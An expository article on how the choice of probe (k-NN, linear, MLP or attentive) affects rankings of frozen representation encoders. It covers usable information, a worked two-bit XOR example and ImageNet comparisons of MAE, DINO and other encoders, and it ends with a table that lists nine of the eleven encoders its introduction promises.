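# How the Choice of Probe Changes Rankings of Learned Representations

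## What a probe measures and what its capacity means

Representation learning is the branch of machine learning that turns raw inputs, such as photographs, speech recordings or DNA sequences, into lists of numbers that other programs can work with. The network that does this is called an encoder, and the numbers it produces for an input are that input's representation. With a good representation of photographs, someone can build a bird classifier or a tumour detector from far fewer labelled examples than they would need starting from pixels. Nobody can try every such task, so researchers compare encoders with a standard test. They freeze the encoder, train a small predictor called a probe on its outputs, and measure how often the probe is right. The result depends on the probe as well as the encoder. Two encoders can swap places when a larger probe replaces a smaller one, in which case researchers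 can say which is better only for a particular probe.

### Where the encoders come from

Most of the encoders in these comparisons come from self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels. *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023) divides the method into two steps. The first creates a target for each image, and the second trains a network to predict that target by ordinary supervised learning. In colourisation, an early example, the network predicts the missing colours of a greyscale photograph. Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016) suggest in *Split-Brain Autoencoders* that this might teach the network something about objects, because recognising a school bus helps it predict the colour yellow.

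Many current methods hide part of the input instead. They usually run on a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches (196 for a common image size) and outputs one vector per patch. It often outputs one extra vector, the class token, which serves as a summary of the whole image. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Lowe, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) describes the two best-known versions. Both hide around 75% of the patches and train the network to predict what is missing. The masked autoencoder, or MAE, predicts the pixels of the hidden patches. I-JEPA predicts the vectors that a second, slowly updated copy of the encoder produces for those patches. After pretraining, researchers discard the part that made the predictions and keep the encoder.

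### The score

Write φ for the frozen encoder and f for the probe, so that f∘φ is the whole pipeline: run φ on the input, then f on the result. The probe family F is the set of predictors that training may turn the probe into, for instance all linear classifiers, or all networks with one hidden layer of a given width. E is the error on test data. Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues (2023), in *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking*, write the number that a benchmark reports for an encoder as

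score(φ, F) = min E(f∘φ), with the minimum over all f in F.

This is the lowest error that any probe in the family F can reach on that encoder's outputs. The score therefore depends on both the representation and the probe family. A leaderboard that gives one number per encoder has fixed F without stating it. Zaiem and colleagues wrote down the formula to ask whether a ranking under one F holds under another, and on most of their speech tasks it did not. They also give two possible alternatives, the minimum over all probe families and the minimum over all families within some capacity limit. Neither can be computed in practice, because that would require training every known architecture on every encoder and task.

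Even the plain formula is an idealisation, because labs don't search F for the lowest test error. They train the probe on labelled examples, choose settings on a validation set and then measure the test error. The result is at or above the minimum, by an amount that depends on the number of labels and how well the training went. Alain and Bengio (2016) point out in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* that fitting a linear probe with the usual classification loss is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. This guarantee does not extend to probes with hidden layers.

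### The usual protocols, from least to most freedom

A k-nearest-neighbours classifier (k-NN) requires no training. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), who introduced the DINO encoder in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, store the representation of every labelled training image, find the 20 most similar to a test image's, and predict its class by a vote that gives closer neighbours more weight. The method relies directly on distances in the representation. This can be a weakness because, as Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024) warn in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, dimensions may differ in scale and need normalising first.

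A linear probe multiplies the representation by a learned matrix and adds a learned offset to get one score per class. It can ignore a useless dimension by giving it zero weight, which k-NN can't do. But it can only draw flat boundaries between classes, while k-NN can follow curved ones. So a linear probe won't always beat k-NN, even though it has "more freedom" in this ordering, meaning that more of the predictor is fitted to the labels.

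An MLP probe has one or more hidden layers between the representation and the output, so it can detect combinations of features that no linear probe can, such as "feature A or feature B but not both".

All of these normally take a single vector per input, which for a vision transformer is the class token or the average of the patch vectors. An attentive probe receives all the patch vectors and learns how much weight to give each before it classifies. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) argues for attentive probing of encoders like MAE, whose pretraining spreads useful information over the patches and does not require a summary vector. *Physics-Aware Self-Supervised Pretraining on Multi-Domain Raman Spectra* (2026) uses the same protocol in spectroscopy and treats it as a halfway point between linear probing and fine-tuning.

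Speech and video representations can also be probed with sequence decoders, such as recurrent networks, which read an encoder's outputs in order. The speech encoders that Zaiem and colleagues tested output a vector every 20 milliseconds. Linear probes for emotion or intent usually average those vectors over a whole utterance, which discards the order that a sequence decoder would keep. The effect of changing the probe varies a lot between encoders. *Self-supervised behavior encoders rarely beat a training-free baseline* (2026) scored representations of animal behaviour with a linear classifier and two more flexible readouts, a one-hidden-layer MLP and a convolutional network that runs over time. It reports gains of 3.3 to 28.1 points over the linear classifier, with the largest gains for the representations that had the worst linear scores.

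Fine-tuning also trains the encoder, so it measures the best network that training can reach from φ rather than φ itself. *Attention, Please!* makes the same distinction, saying that k-NN and linear probing assess a frozen representation while fine-tuning assesses an initialisation. This matters for text encoders, which have long been tested mainly by fine-tuning. *Separating Representation from Reconstruction Enables Scalable Text Encoders* (2026) objects that a good score after fine-tuning may come from the pretrained representation or from the fine-tuning, and that it is hard to tell which. It instead evaluates the frozen outputs with a linear probe and k-NN, which takes less than five minutes on one GPU for a model with 250 million parameters.

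### How linear probes became the standard

The practice developed in vision in 2016. *Colorful Image Colorization* (2016) froze a network that had learned to colour photographs, trained linear classifiers on each of its convolutional layers, and measured how well they sorted images into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. Later that year, Zhang and colleagues used the same test to benchmark many pretraining methods. A linear probe on the fourth layer classified 32.6% of images correctly for the colourisation network, 48.3% for a network trained with ImageNet's labels, and 16.3% for a network with random weights. Because the results differed so much and the probes were all of the same kind, it was natural to attribute the differences to the encoders.

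In *Self-Labelling via Simultaneous Clustering and Representation Learning*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) called linear probes the standard approach and explained that such classifiers rely heavily on the representation "since their discriminative power is low". *Random Teachers are Good Teachers* (2023) gives a similar reason, that a linear model adds no ability to learn features, so its accuracy adequately measures the features already there.

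The argument does show that the encoder deserves credit for a good linear score. But a low score doesn't necessarily mean the encoder is poor, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't use. A recent textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), describes linear probing as showing both how much semantic information a representation holds and how easily it can be extracted. A single accuracy figure can't separate these two quantities.

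Alain and Bengio introduced the word "probe" for these classifiers and compared them to thermometers placed at different points in a network. Each layer of a network computes its output from the layer below, so it can't contain more information about the label than that layer did. Yet in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the error of Alain and Bengio's linear probes fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they list, because the information had become easier for a linear classifier to use. They illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a raw printout of an image file's bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would warn someone in time. A linear probe therefore measures the information that linear classifiers can use, and a different family of classifiers may be able to use a different amount.

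### Four meanings of capacity

When people call a probe "small" or "high-capacity", they may mean any of four things. The most basic is the richness of F, the range of functions the probe can express. An MLP probe has more capacity in this sense than a linear probe on the same vector, because it can compute everything the linear probe can and more.

Parameter count is the usual but rough measure of a probe's capacity. To transcribe the LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, Zaiem and colleagues used a two-layer recurrent decoder with 39.9 million parameters and, as the alternative, a 16-layer Conformer (a transformer with added convolutions) with 11.2 million. The recurrent network has more parameters but the Conformer is deeper, so which has the greater capacity depends on the measure. Parameter count also varies with the encoder. A linear probe needs one weight per input dimension per class,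 so the same probe is larger on a wider encoder. In a 2016 vision study, Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by resizing every layer's output to between 9,000 and 10,000 numbers, so that no layer would benefit just from having more of them.

Probes also differ in which encoder outputs they can read, and adding a few parameters can greatly widen that access. Take a transformer with vectors of 768 numbers and a task with 1,000 classes. A linear probe on one vector has 769,000 parameters. The simplest attentive probe in *Attention, Please!* learns one additional vector of 768 numbers, compares it with every patch to get the weights, and classifies the weighted average. This adds only 0.1% to the parameter count but lets the probe pick out the patches that matter. A probe can also read more layers. With one DINO encoder, Caron and colleagues got 76.1% from a linear probe on the last layer's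 class token, 76.6% when they joined the last two layers' tokens together and 77.0% with the last four. The last probe had about four times as many parameters as the first, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from access alone. Some authors use the data to decide which outputs to read. Zaiem and colleagues learn a weight for every layer along with the probe, and Lowe and colleagues run their linear probe on both the class token and the patch average and report whichever does better.

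The last meaning of capacity covers regularisation and training time, which limit the functions a probe will reach in practice. Ridge regression, the linear probe in *Separating Representation from Reconstruction*, minimises squared error plus a penalty λ times the squared size of the weights. As λ grows, training pushes the weights towards zero, so the probe reaches far fewer functions even though it can still express the same ones in principle. The best penalty differs between encoders and datasets, so *Let Go of Your Labels with Unsupervised Transfer* (2024) searches 96 values between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶ before reporting a linear score. This search takes about eight hours on ImageNet.

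Stopping training too early has a similar effect to a heavy penalty. *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) found that linear evaluation was sensitive to the learning-rate schedule and sometimes needed many passes through the data to converge. Preprocessing can also change a probe's effective capacity. Marks and colleagues report that normalising the representation before probing made no significant difference for some encoders but helped others a great deal, especially those pretrained by masking. A fixed rescaling adds no new functions to a linear probe, since rescaling followed by a linear layer is still linear. Presumably it lets training find a good function sooner. Two papers can therefore report "linear probe accuracy" for the same encoder using probes with quite different effective capacities.

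### Reversals and rank correlation

A reversal is a pair of representations whose order under one probe family is the opposite of their order under another. To summarise a whole list of encoders, researchers mostly use Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the n encoders under each probe, take the difference d between each encoder's two ranks, and compute

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

Identical orders give 1, exactly opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders come out around 0.

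Caron and colleagues, for example, pretrained the same small vision transformer with four methods (MoCo-v2, BYOL, SwAV and DINO) and scored each on ImageNet with a linear probe and with k-NN.

| Method | Linear (%) | k-NN (%) | Linear rank | k-NN rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 76.1 | 72.8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SwAV | 71.8 | 64.7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| MoCo-v2 | 71.6 | 62.0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| BYOL | 71.4 | 66.6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

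The squared rank differences add up to 6, so ρ = 1 − 36/60 = 0.4. Two of the six pairs change order, because BYOL trails SwAV and MoCo-v2 under the linear probe but leads them under k-NN.

These two reversals depend on small differences in linear accuracy. The k-NN gaps are 1.9 and 4.6 points, but the linear gaps are only 0.4 and 0.2, smaller than the 0.9 points that DINO gained when its linear probe read four layers. Caron and colleagues also warn that linear accuracy varies considerably with the learning rate. A cautious reading is that k-NN separates three encoders that the linear probe scores about equally. When the same four methods trained a ResNet-50, no pair reversed (BYOL and SwAV tied under k-NN) and ρ was 0.95. The comparison also includes only four encoders. Of the 24 ways to order four items, nine give a ρ of 0.4 or more against any fixed order, so a value like that is weak evidence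 about whether the probes agree.

Rank correlations are more stable when more encoders are compared. Across 26 encoders with normalised representations, Marks and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between linear and k-NN rankings on ImageNet. Full fine-tuning agreed least with the other protocols, with an average correlation of 0.79, which is unsurprising because it changes the encoder. But a high ρ over a long list can hide a swap at the top, which matters most to someone choosing an encoder. If two rankings of 26 encoders differ only in the order of the top two, ρ is still 0.9993.

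## Why a larger probe can reverse an order

Some reversals happen only because the gap between two representations is small or training was badly tuned. But two representations can also swap ranks when researchers have unlimited labels and find the best probe in each family, because a larger probe helps some representations more than others.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use a prediction game to measure what a probe family can get out of a representation. A player predicts a label Y by giving each class a probability, and pays a loss of −log₂ p, where p is the probability they gave to the correct class. Certainty in the right answer costs nothing, a probability of one half costs one bit, and a probability of one quarter costs two. The player may only use predictors from a family F. Write L(Z, F)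 for the lowest average loss the player can reach after seeing the representation Z, and L(∅, F) for the lowest they can reach without it. The usable information is the difference:

I(Z → Y; F) = L(∅, F) − L(Z, F).

Both losses are averages over the whole population, so the definition excludes errors from small samples. Xu and colleagues also require that the probe can always ignore Z, which guarantees that usable information is never negative. A linear probe can ignore Z by setting all its weights to zero. Its offsets can still give each class its overall frequency, which is the best any predictor can do without the input. L(∅, F) is therefore the same for all the usual classification probes, and ranking representations by usable information gives the same order as ranking them by their best log loss.

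If F contains every possible predictor, usable information is Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If Y is a number and F contains only linear predictions with a fixed Gaussian error, usable information is R² (the share of variance that a linear regression explains) multiplied by the variance of Y. So R² and mutual information differ mainly in which predictors F contains.

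### How two curves can cross

Suppose a family G contains every predictor in F and more, as two-layer networks contain all linear classifiers. A player with G can still use the best predictor from F, so L(Z, G) can't be higher than L(Z, F). A plot of the best expected loss against the probe's capacity can therefore fall or stay flat but never rise.

A larger probe family can lower the loss by different amounts on different representations. Suppose Z₁ has a lower loss than Z₂ under a probe family F. The order reverses under a larger family G if the loss falls further on Z₂ than on Z₁, by more than the original gap. The curve of loss against probe capacity also has a floor for each representation Z, which is the uncertainty about Y that would remain even with unlimited computation on Z. If Z₂ starts with a higher loss but has a lower floor, the two curves must cross at some capacity, though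 this may be far beyond any probe that people use. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) measured such curves on two image datasets, and other representations overtook a set of slightly noisy labels once the probes were large enough.

The order cannot reverse if Z₁ is a linear function of Z₂. A probe on Z₂ can reproduce any linear or MLP probe on Z₁ by building that linear function into its first layer, so Z₂ does at least as well at every capacity. A representation also does at least as well at every capacity after encoder outputs are added to it, since the probe can give the new ones zero weight.

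The argument applies only to nested families. Neither k-NN nor the family of linear classifiers contains the other, so switching between them may raise the loss on one representation and lower it on another. The argument also concerns expected loss, and a large probe trained on few labels can overfit and do worse on test data. Xu and colleagues bound the error in an estimate of usable information from n examples. One term of the bound grows with the richness of the family, and the other shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A larger probe can therefore reach a lower loss, but estimating that loss takes more labels.

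### A worked example with two bits

Flip two fair coins and record the results as bits a and b. Let the label be a XOR b, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Both labels are equally likely, so guessing without any input costs one bit. Now compare three representations:

- A is the label itself, flipped with probability 0.2.
- B is the pair (a, b).
- C is the triple (a, b, ab), where ab is the product of the two bits.

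With A, the best guess is to repeat the bit, which is right 80% of the time. The best probabilities are 0.8 for that value and 0.2 for the other, which give an average loss of −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.72 bits and therefore 0.28 bits of usable information. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, can already produce those probabilities, so a larger probe does no better and A's curve is flat.

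With B, a linear probe computes a score s = w₁a + w₂b + c and predicts 1 when s is positive. To get all four inputs right, s would have to be negative at (0,0) and (1,1) and positive at (0,1) and (1,0). But the scores at (0,0) and (1,1) add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores at (0,1) and (1,0). The same total can't be both negative and positive, so the probe gets at least one input wrong and its accuracy is at most 75%. The rule "predict 1 unless both bits are 0" reaches 75%.

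Logistic regression extracts no information here, even though a linear probe can be right three times out of four. It turns a score s into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) that the label is 1. Suppose it follows the 75% rule, with a score of −1 at (0,0) and 1 at both (0,1) and (1,0). Because the score is linear, it must then be 3 at (1,1), where the correct label is 0. The probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.73 on three inputs and only 0.05 on the fourth. Its average loss is 1.44 bits, which is worse than the one bit it would get by answering "50%" every time.

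The best logistic regression on B has zero weights and extracts 0 bits. Log loss is a convex function of the score, so replacing the scores at (0,0) and (1,1) with their average can't increase the total loss, and the same is true for (0,1) and (1,0). A linear score has the same sum over each pair, so this averaging gives all four inputs the same score. A probe that gives every input the same probability can't have a loss below one bit, so no linear score can either.

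An MLP with two hidden units solves the task. Let h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1). Then h₁ − 2h₂ is 0 when the bits match and 1 when they differ. The output layer can subtract one half and multiply by a large number, which pushes the probabilities arbitrarily close to 0 and 1, so the loss approaches zero and the usable information is 1 bit.

With C, the encoder has already computed the nonlinear term ab. A linear probe can therefore compute a XOR b as a + b − 2ab, so it also gets 100% and 1 bit.

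| Representation | Linear: accuracy | Linear: usable information | MLP: accuracy | MLP: usable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, noisy label | 80% | 0.28 bits | 80% | 0.28 bits |
| B, (a, b) | 75% | 0 bits | 100% | 1 bit |
| C, (a, b, ab) | 100% | 1 bit | 100% | 1 bit |

A scores higher than B with a linear probe but lower with an MLP. Someone who chose A for its linear score and then trained a small network on top of it would lose 20 points of accuracy. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) use a longer version of this example, where the label is the parity of many bits, to show that the order can also depend on how many labelled examples the probe gets.

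Under a linear probe, B's accuracy is only five points below A's, but its usable information is zero. That zero depends on how logistic regression assigns probabilities. If the probe keeps the 75% rule but can set one probability freely on each side of its boundary, it can match the true frequencies by giving label 1 a probability of zero when both bits are 0 and two thirds otherwise. The average loss then drops to 0.69 bits and the usable information rises to 0.31, slightly above A's 0.28. With the same straight boundary, B now beats A on log loss but still has lower accuracy.

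The MLP also gives B and C the same score, although C is much easier for a simple classifier to use. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, prove a general version of this. They score the similarity of two representations by how well predictors from a given family can reconstruct each one from the other, and take the worse of the two results. This score cannot fall as the family grows. The similarity of B and C is 1 under an MLP but 0.91 under linear maps (with an offset), because the best linear guess at ab leaves a third of its variance unexplained. That third is the difference between 0 bits and 1 bit for logistic regression, so a high similarity score does not guarantee that two representations will do equally well with a small probe. Almudévar and Ortega checked the rise in similarity on thousands of pairs of layers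 from 58 vision models. Allowing rescaling as well as rotation raised the score for every pair, and allowing any linear map raised it again.

### Taking the limits off the probe

If F contains every function, B and C tie at 1 bit and A stays at 0.28. In that limit no encoder can beat its own input. This is the data processing inequality, which for an input X and an encoder φ reads

I(φ(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y),

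where I is mutual information. The proof is short in terms of probes. Running a probe f on φ(X) is the same as running f∘φ on X. An unrestricted family already contains f∘φ, so anyone who has X can match whatever f achieves.

The proof fails for a restricted family because f∘φ may be too complicated to belong to it. C is a function of B, yet it beats B by a full bit under logistic regression. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so the encrypted message and its plain text have the same mutual information with a label such as the topic. But the encrypted version has almost no usable information for any ordinary text classifier. Decrypting it creates usable information, and an encoder is useful for the same reason.

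Xu and colleagues also found this difference in video. They made clips of handwritten digits moving along fully predictable paths, so every pair of frames had the same mutual information, and they could not use it to work out the order. When they restricted the predictor to a particular neural network, usable information generally fell as the frames got further apart, and they could use it to recover the order of frames less than nine steps apart.

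*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states in decoder-only transformers, which read text from left to right and predict the next token (a word or part of one). Billions of comparisons on six models found no two prompts with the same hidden state. The proof assumes smooth activation functions and no quantisation, which rounds numbers to save memory. It applies to randomly initialised networks as well as trained ones, so an unrestricted probe would give the same score to a trained model, an untrained model and the plain text.

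Nikolaou and colleagues also recover the text in practice. Their algorithm works through the hidden states in order, feeding candidate tokens to the model until one reproduces the state at that position. This is far more than any normal probe does, and it requires a copy of the model. According to *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), the hidden states determine the input, and the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

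### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, nevertheless argue for using the best-performing probe available, however complex. They take the purpose of probing to be to find out how much information a representation R holds about a linguistic property T, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They identify this with the mutual information, H(T) − H(T | R), where H(T) is the initial uncertainty about the property and H(T | R) is what remains once R is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly, but the expected loss of any probe q satisfies

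loss of q = H(T | R) + (average error in q's probabilities).

The error term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is never negative. Subtracting a probe's loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, a weak probe just measures the information less accurately. Researchers had worried that a strong probe might learn the task itself and so make the representation look better than it was. Control tasks are one attempt to detect this. Pimentel and colleagues call the distinction between learning the task and finding the structure in the representation a false dichotomy, because the two are the same in information-theoretic terms.

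Their argument is strongest when someone wants to know whether information is present at all. Xu and colleagues studied representations trained to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, from an adversary network. On three datasets, the training worked against the kind of adversary it had used, but other kinds of network could usually extract more information about the attribute. A low score from a weak probe would therefore give false reassurance that the attribute was hidden.

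Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, provide evidence that larger probes give higher estimates of mutual information. They probed XLS-R, a speech encoder with 24 transformer layers and 300 million parameters, to see which of 76 words an audio clip contained. At each of five layers, they trained a linear probe and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units. They also used the later layers of XLS-R as a third probe, fine-tuning them while keeping the earlier layers frozen. Fine-tuning gave the highest estimates, followed by the MLP and then the linear probe.

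The linear probe's estimates peaked in the middle of the network. As in Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, the rise can only mean that the information became easier for a linear probe to use. Choi and colleagues conclude that the later layers still hold the information in nonlinear form. Their comparison is weakened because the capacity of the fine-tuning probe changes with depth. Fine-tuning from an early layer trains most of the network, while fine-tuning from a late one trains very little. The peak also appeared only when they classified words, not phonemes (individual speech sounds). As with B, accuracy and information sometimes disagreed. In the early layers, fine-tuning had slightly lower accuracy than the linear probe but a higher information estimate.

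Even a strong probe's estimate may be far from the true mutual information. For each estimate, Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 MLPs of varying depth and width and kept the best. They compared BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence, with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In principle, BERT's vector can't contain less information, because it determines the word, and the word determines the fastText vector. Yet in predicting parts of speech, BERT had the higher estimate in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, compared with 0.23 for the best probe on fastText. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from limited training data. So even the strongest probe someone can train gives a ranking for one probe family and one dataset, and that ranking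 can differ from the ranking by mutual information.

### The case for ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection. They assume that BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors, so, by the data processing inequality, its output has exactly as much information about grammar as the original sentence. A perfect probe would therefore reveal something about the language but nothing about BERT. They accept that simpler probes may show how easily the information can be extracted, and recommend that future work define ease of extraction more rigorously.

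In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) conclude instead from the same result that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. They imagine a representation that gives every sentence a unique, arbitrary integer. It has the same mutual information with any property as BERT does, but nobody would want to build a classifier on it. They treat the choice of F as a hypothesis about the form in which a representation stores a property. A good linear score is informative because it supports the hypothesis that the property is available in linear form, and that hypothesis could have been false.

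Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, also defend the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues reject. They argue that one can use information theory to tell a rich representation from a probe that has learned the task. Whitney and colleagues object to mutual information as a score because it ignores how many examples and how much computation a predictor needs. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Shannon information in general, and proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

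Causal abstraction, a related field, has the same problem as probing. It tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm by mapping the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables and checking that changes to either have matching effects. Most researchers only allow linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with unrestricted maps, and under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm. They even got a perfect match on a grammatical task for language models with random weights. Since every network passes the unrestricted test, it can't be used to compare networks.

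The objection seems decisive for ranking encoders. The strongest-probe argument is valid for its own question, but in the limit it ties every encoder that loses nothing relevant, and the raw input always shares first place. Pimentel later revised his own framework with Cotterell in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021). They say that the earlier analysis covered only the limit of unlimited data, where there is "no point in using pre-trained functions". They replace mutual information with the amount of information a learner can extract after seeing a given number of labelled examples. Processing the input can increase this amount, so an encoder can beat raw text. As the number of examples grows, the amount converges to the usable information of the learner's probe family, which equals the mutual information only if that family includes the true distribution.

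## Image encoders under linear and attentive probes

Theory shows that ranking reversals are possible, but not how often they happen with real encoders. Vision transformers are a good test case because a linear probe normally reads one vector per image, while an attentive probe can read all the patch vectors. On ImageNet, switching from linear to attentive probes adds 24 points to one encoder's accuracy and less than one point to several others.

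### One summary or many patches

Joint-embedding methods such as DINO and BYOL feed a network two differently cropped or recoloured versions of a photograph and train it to produce similar vectors for both. Contrastive methods such as MoCo v3 also push apart the vectors of different photographs. Both kinds of pretraining optimise one vector that describes the whole image, and a linear probe can use that vector directly.

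Masked image modelling scores predictions patch by patch, so it does not require the encoder to build a single vector for the whole image. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced MAE, describes the model's class token as a "dummy" added for later use by a classifier. It reports similar results from averaging the patches instead.

*Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) explains why neither the average of all patches nor the class token is a good input for linear probing of a masked encoder. An ImageNet label describes only part of the picture, so averaging all patches mixes the object with its background. The class token mainly helps the network build good patch vectors during masked pretraining. The paper therefore adds a small attention layer before the linear classifier and calls this attentive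 probing. Contrastive and other joint-embedding encoders gained little from it. With ViT-B, the base vision transformer (about 86 million parameters), accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.0% for MoCo v3 and from 77.3% to 77.8% for DINO.

The same paper suggests that ImageNet itself may favour contrastive encoders. Random crops of a photograph overlap most near its centre, where ImageNet's objects usually are. In the paper's attention maps, MoCo v3 attends mainly to the central object, while MAE attends to almost every patch. If so, contrastive encoders get higher linear-probe scores on ImageNet partly because they ignore the edges of the picture.

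### MAE against MoCo v3

He and colleagues had already found a reversal in ranking in 2021. They compared MAE with MoCo v3 on the same architecture, ViT-L (304 million parameters in 24 blocks), with both pretrained on ImageNet. With a linear probe, MoCo v3 scored 77.6% and MAE 73.5%. MAE's best reported linear score at this size, 75.8%, is still lower than MoCo v3's.

He and colleagues unfroze the last few blocks of each encoder and trained them along with the classifier. Unfreezing one block raised MAE's accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. MAE beat MoCo v3 whenever at least one block was unfrozen, and led by 2.6 points at four blocks. They conclude that MAE's features are less linearly separable than MoCo v3's but are stronger nonlinear features.

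An unfrozen block acts as a large probe on the output of the block below, except that it starts from pretrained weights. It is nonlinear and can also move information between patches, so the gain could come from either. Training only the MLP half of the last block, which processes each vector on its own, brought MAE to 79.1%. That is 5.6 points of the 7.5-point gain, so most of the gain didn't require a new way of combining patches. Some of the gain may also come from the training recipe, since the unfrozen blocks were trained with much heavier data augmentation than the linear probe.

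### Attentive pooling step by step

Call the patch vectors x₁ to x_N. The simplest attentive probe learns one extra vector q, called the query, and works as follows:

1. Take the dot product of the query with each patch vector, which gives a score sₙ = q·xₙ.
2. Turn the scores into weights with a softmax, wₙ = exp(sₙ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
3. Add up the patch vectors using these weights, y = Σₙ wₙxₙ.
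4. Give y to a linear classifier.

Training adjusts the query and the classifier together. Suppose a bird covers 20 of an image's 196 patches. A plain average gives the bird about 10% of the weight. If the query's score is 3 higher on bird patches than elsewhere, each bird patch gets e³ ≈ 20 times the weight of any other patch, and the bird gets about 70% of the total.

If the query is all zeros, every patch gets the same weight and y is the plain average. Attentive probes therefore include every linear probe on averaged patches, and with enough labels and good training they can't do worse than those linear probes. They don't include the linear probe on the class token, because they don't use that token, so switching from the class token to attentive pooling could lower an encoder's score.

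Most attentive probes use several sets of attention weights, so that one set can emphasize a bird's beak and another its tail. The usual design, multi-head cross-attention, multiplies each patch vector x by a learned key matrix and splits the result into M slices, one per head. Head j computes its weights by comparing a short query qⱼ with only its own slice, Kⱼx, where Kⱼ is the part of the key matrix that produces that slice. A second learned matrix, the value matrix, transforms the patch vectors before the weights are applied. Each head outputs a few numbers, and the classifier takes the outputs of all heads as input.

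"Efficient probing", the method that *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* proposes, removes the key matrix. The score for head j is

qⱼ·(Kⱼx) = (Kⱼᵀqⱼ)·x.

The bracket on the right is a vector with as many numbers as x. Efficient probing learns this vector, uⱼ, directly. On ViT-B, where each vector has 768 numbers, this replaces about 590,000 parameters with 768 per query. No function is lost, because any uⱼ can be written as Kⱼᵀqⱼ for some key matrix and short query. With 12 queries on MAE, efficient probing scored 75.1% with 1.36 million parameters, and a probe with a key matrix scored the same with 1.95 million. Deleting the key matrix but keeping the short queries instead limits each query to a twelfth of every patch vector, and accuracy falls to 72.9%.

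### A smaller probe with a higher score

These two probes have almost the same capacity and very different parameter counts. A reduced version of efficient probing makes the point more strongly. It has 48 queries, and its value matrix shrinks the output from 768 numbers to 96. Its parameters are easy to count:

| Part | Efficient probe | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 48 × 768 = 36,864 | none |
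| Value matrix | 96 × 768 = 73,728 | none |
| Classifier for 1,000 classes | 97 × 1,000 = 97,000 | 769 × 1,000 = 769,000 |
| Total | 207,592 | 769,000 |

On MAE, the reduced probe scores 70.3%, compared with 67.7% for the linear probe on the class token. The reduced probe has about a quarter as many parameters, and its classifier is much more restricted, since it must separate 1,000 classes using 96 numbers. But it can choose patches differently for every image, which a linear probe of any size can't do. Each probe can therefore represent functions that the other can't.

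Adding parameters to a probe doesn't guarantee a better score. On the same encoder, a much heavier attentive probe with an additional MLP after the attention layer scored 74.1%, while the standard efficient probe, with 32 queries and 1.4 million parameters, scored 75.6%.

### The ranking on ImageNet

*Attention, Please!* scores 19 encoders on ImageNet with a linear probe and with efficient probing. The table shows 11 of them. CAPI is a masked method that predicts cluster assignments instead of pixels. CLIP and SigLIP learn to match images with captions, DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine joint embedding with masking, and DiT learns to generate images by removing noise. A star marks a linear probe on averaged patches.

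| Encoder | Backbone | Linear (%) | Efficient (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | ViT-L | 86.6 | 87.1 | 0.5 |
| DINOv2 | ViT-L | 85.2 | 85.6 | 0.4 |
| SigLIP | ViT-L | 84.1* | 86.1 | 2.0 |
| CLIP | ViT-L | 82.3 | 83.4 | 1.1 |
| CAPI | ViT-L | 81.5 | 83.6 | 2.1 |
| iBOT | ViT-B | 78.7 | 79.2 | 0.5 |
| DINO | ViT-B | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.5 |
| MAE | ViT-L | 76.0 | 79.3 | 3.3 |
| BYOL | ResNet-50 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 0.8 |
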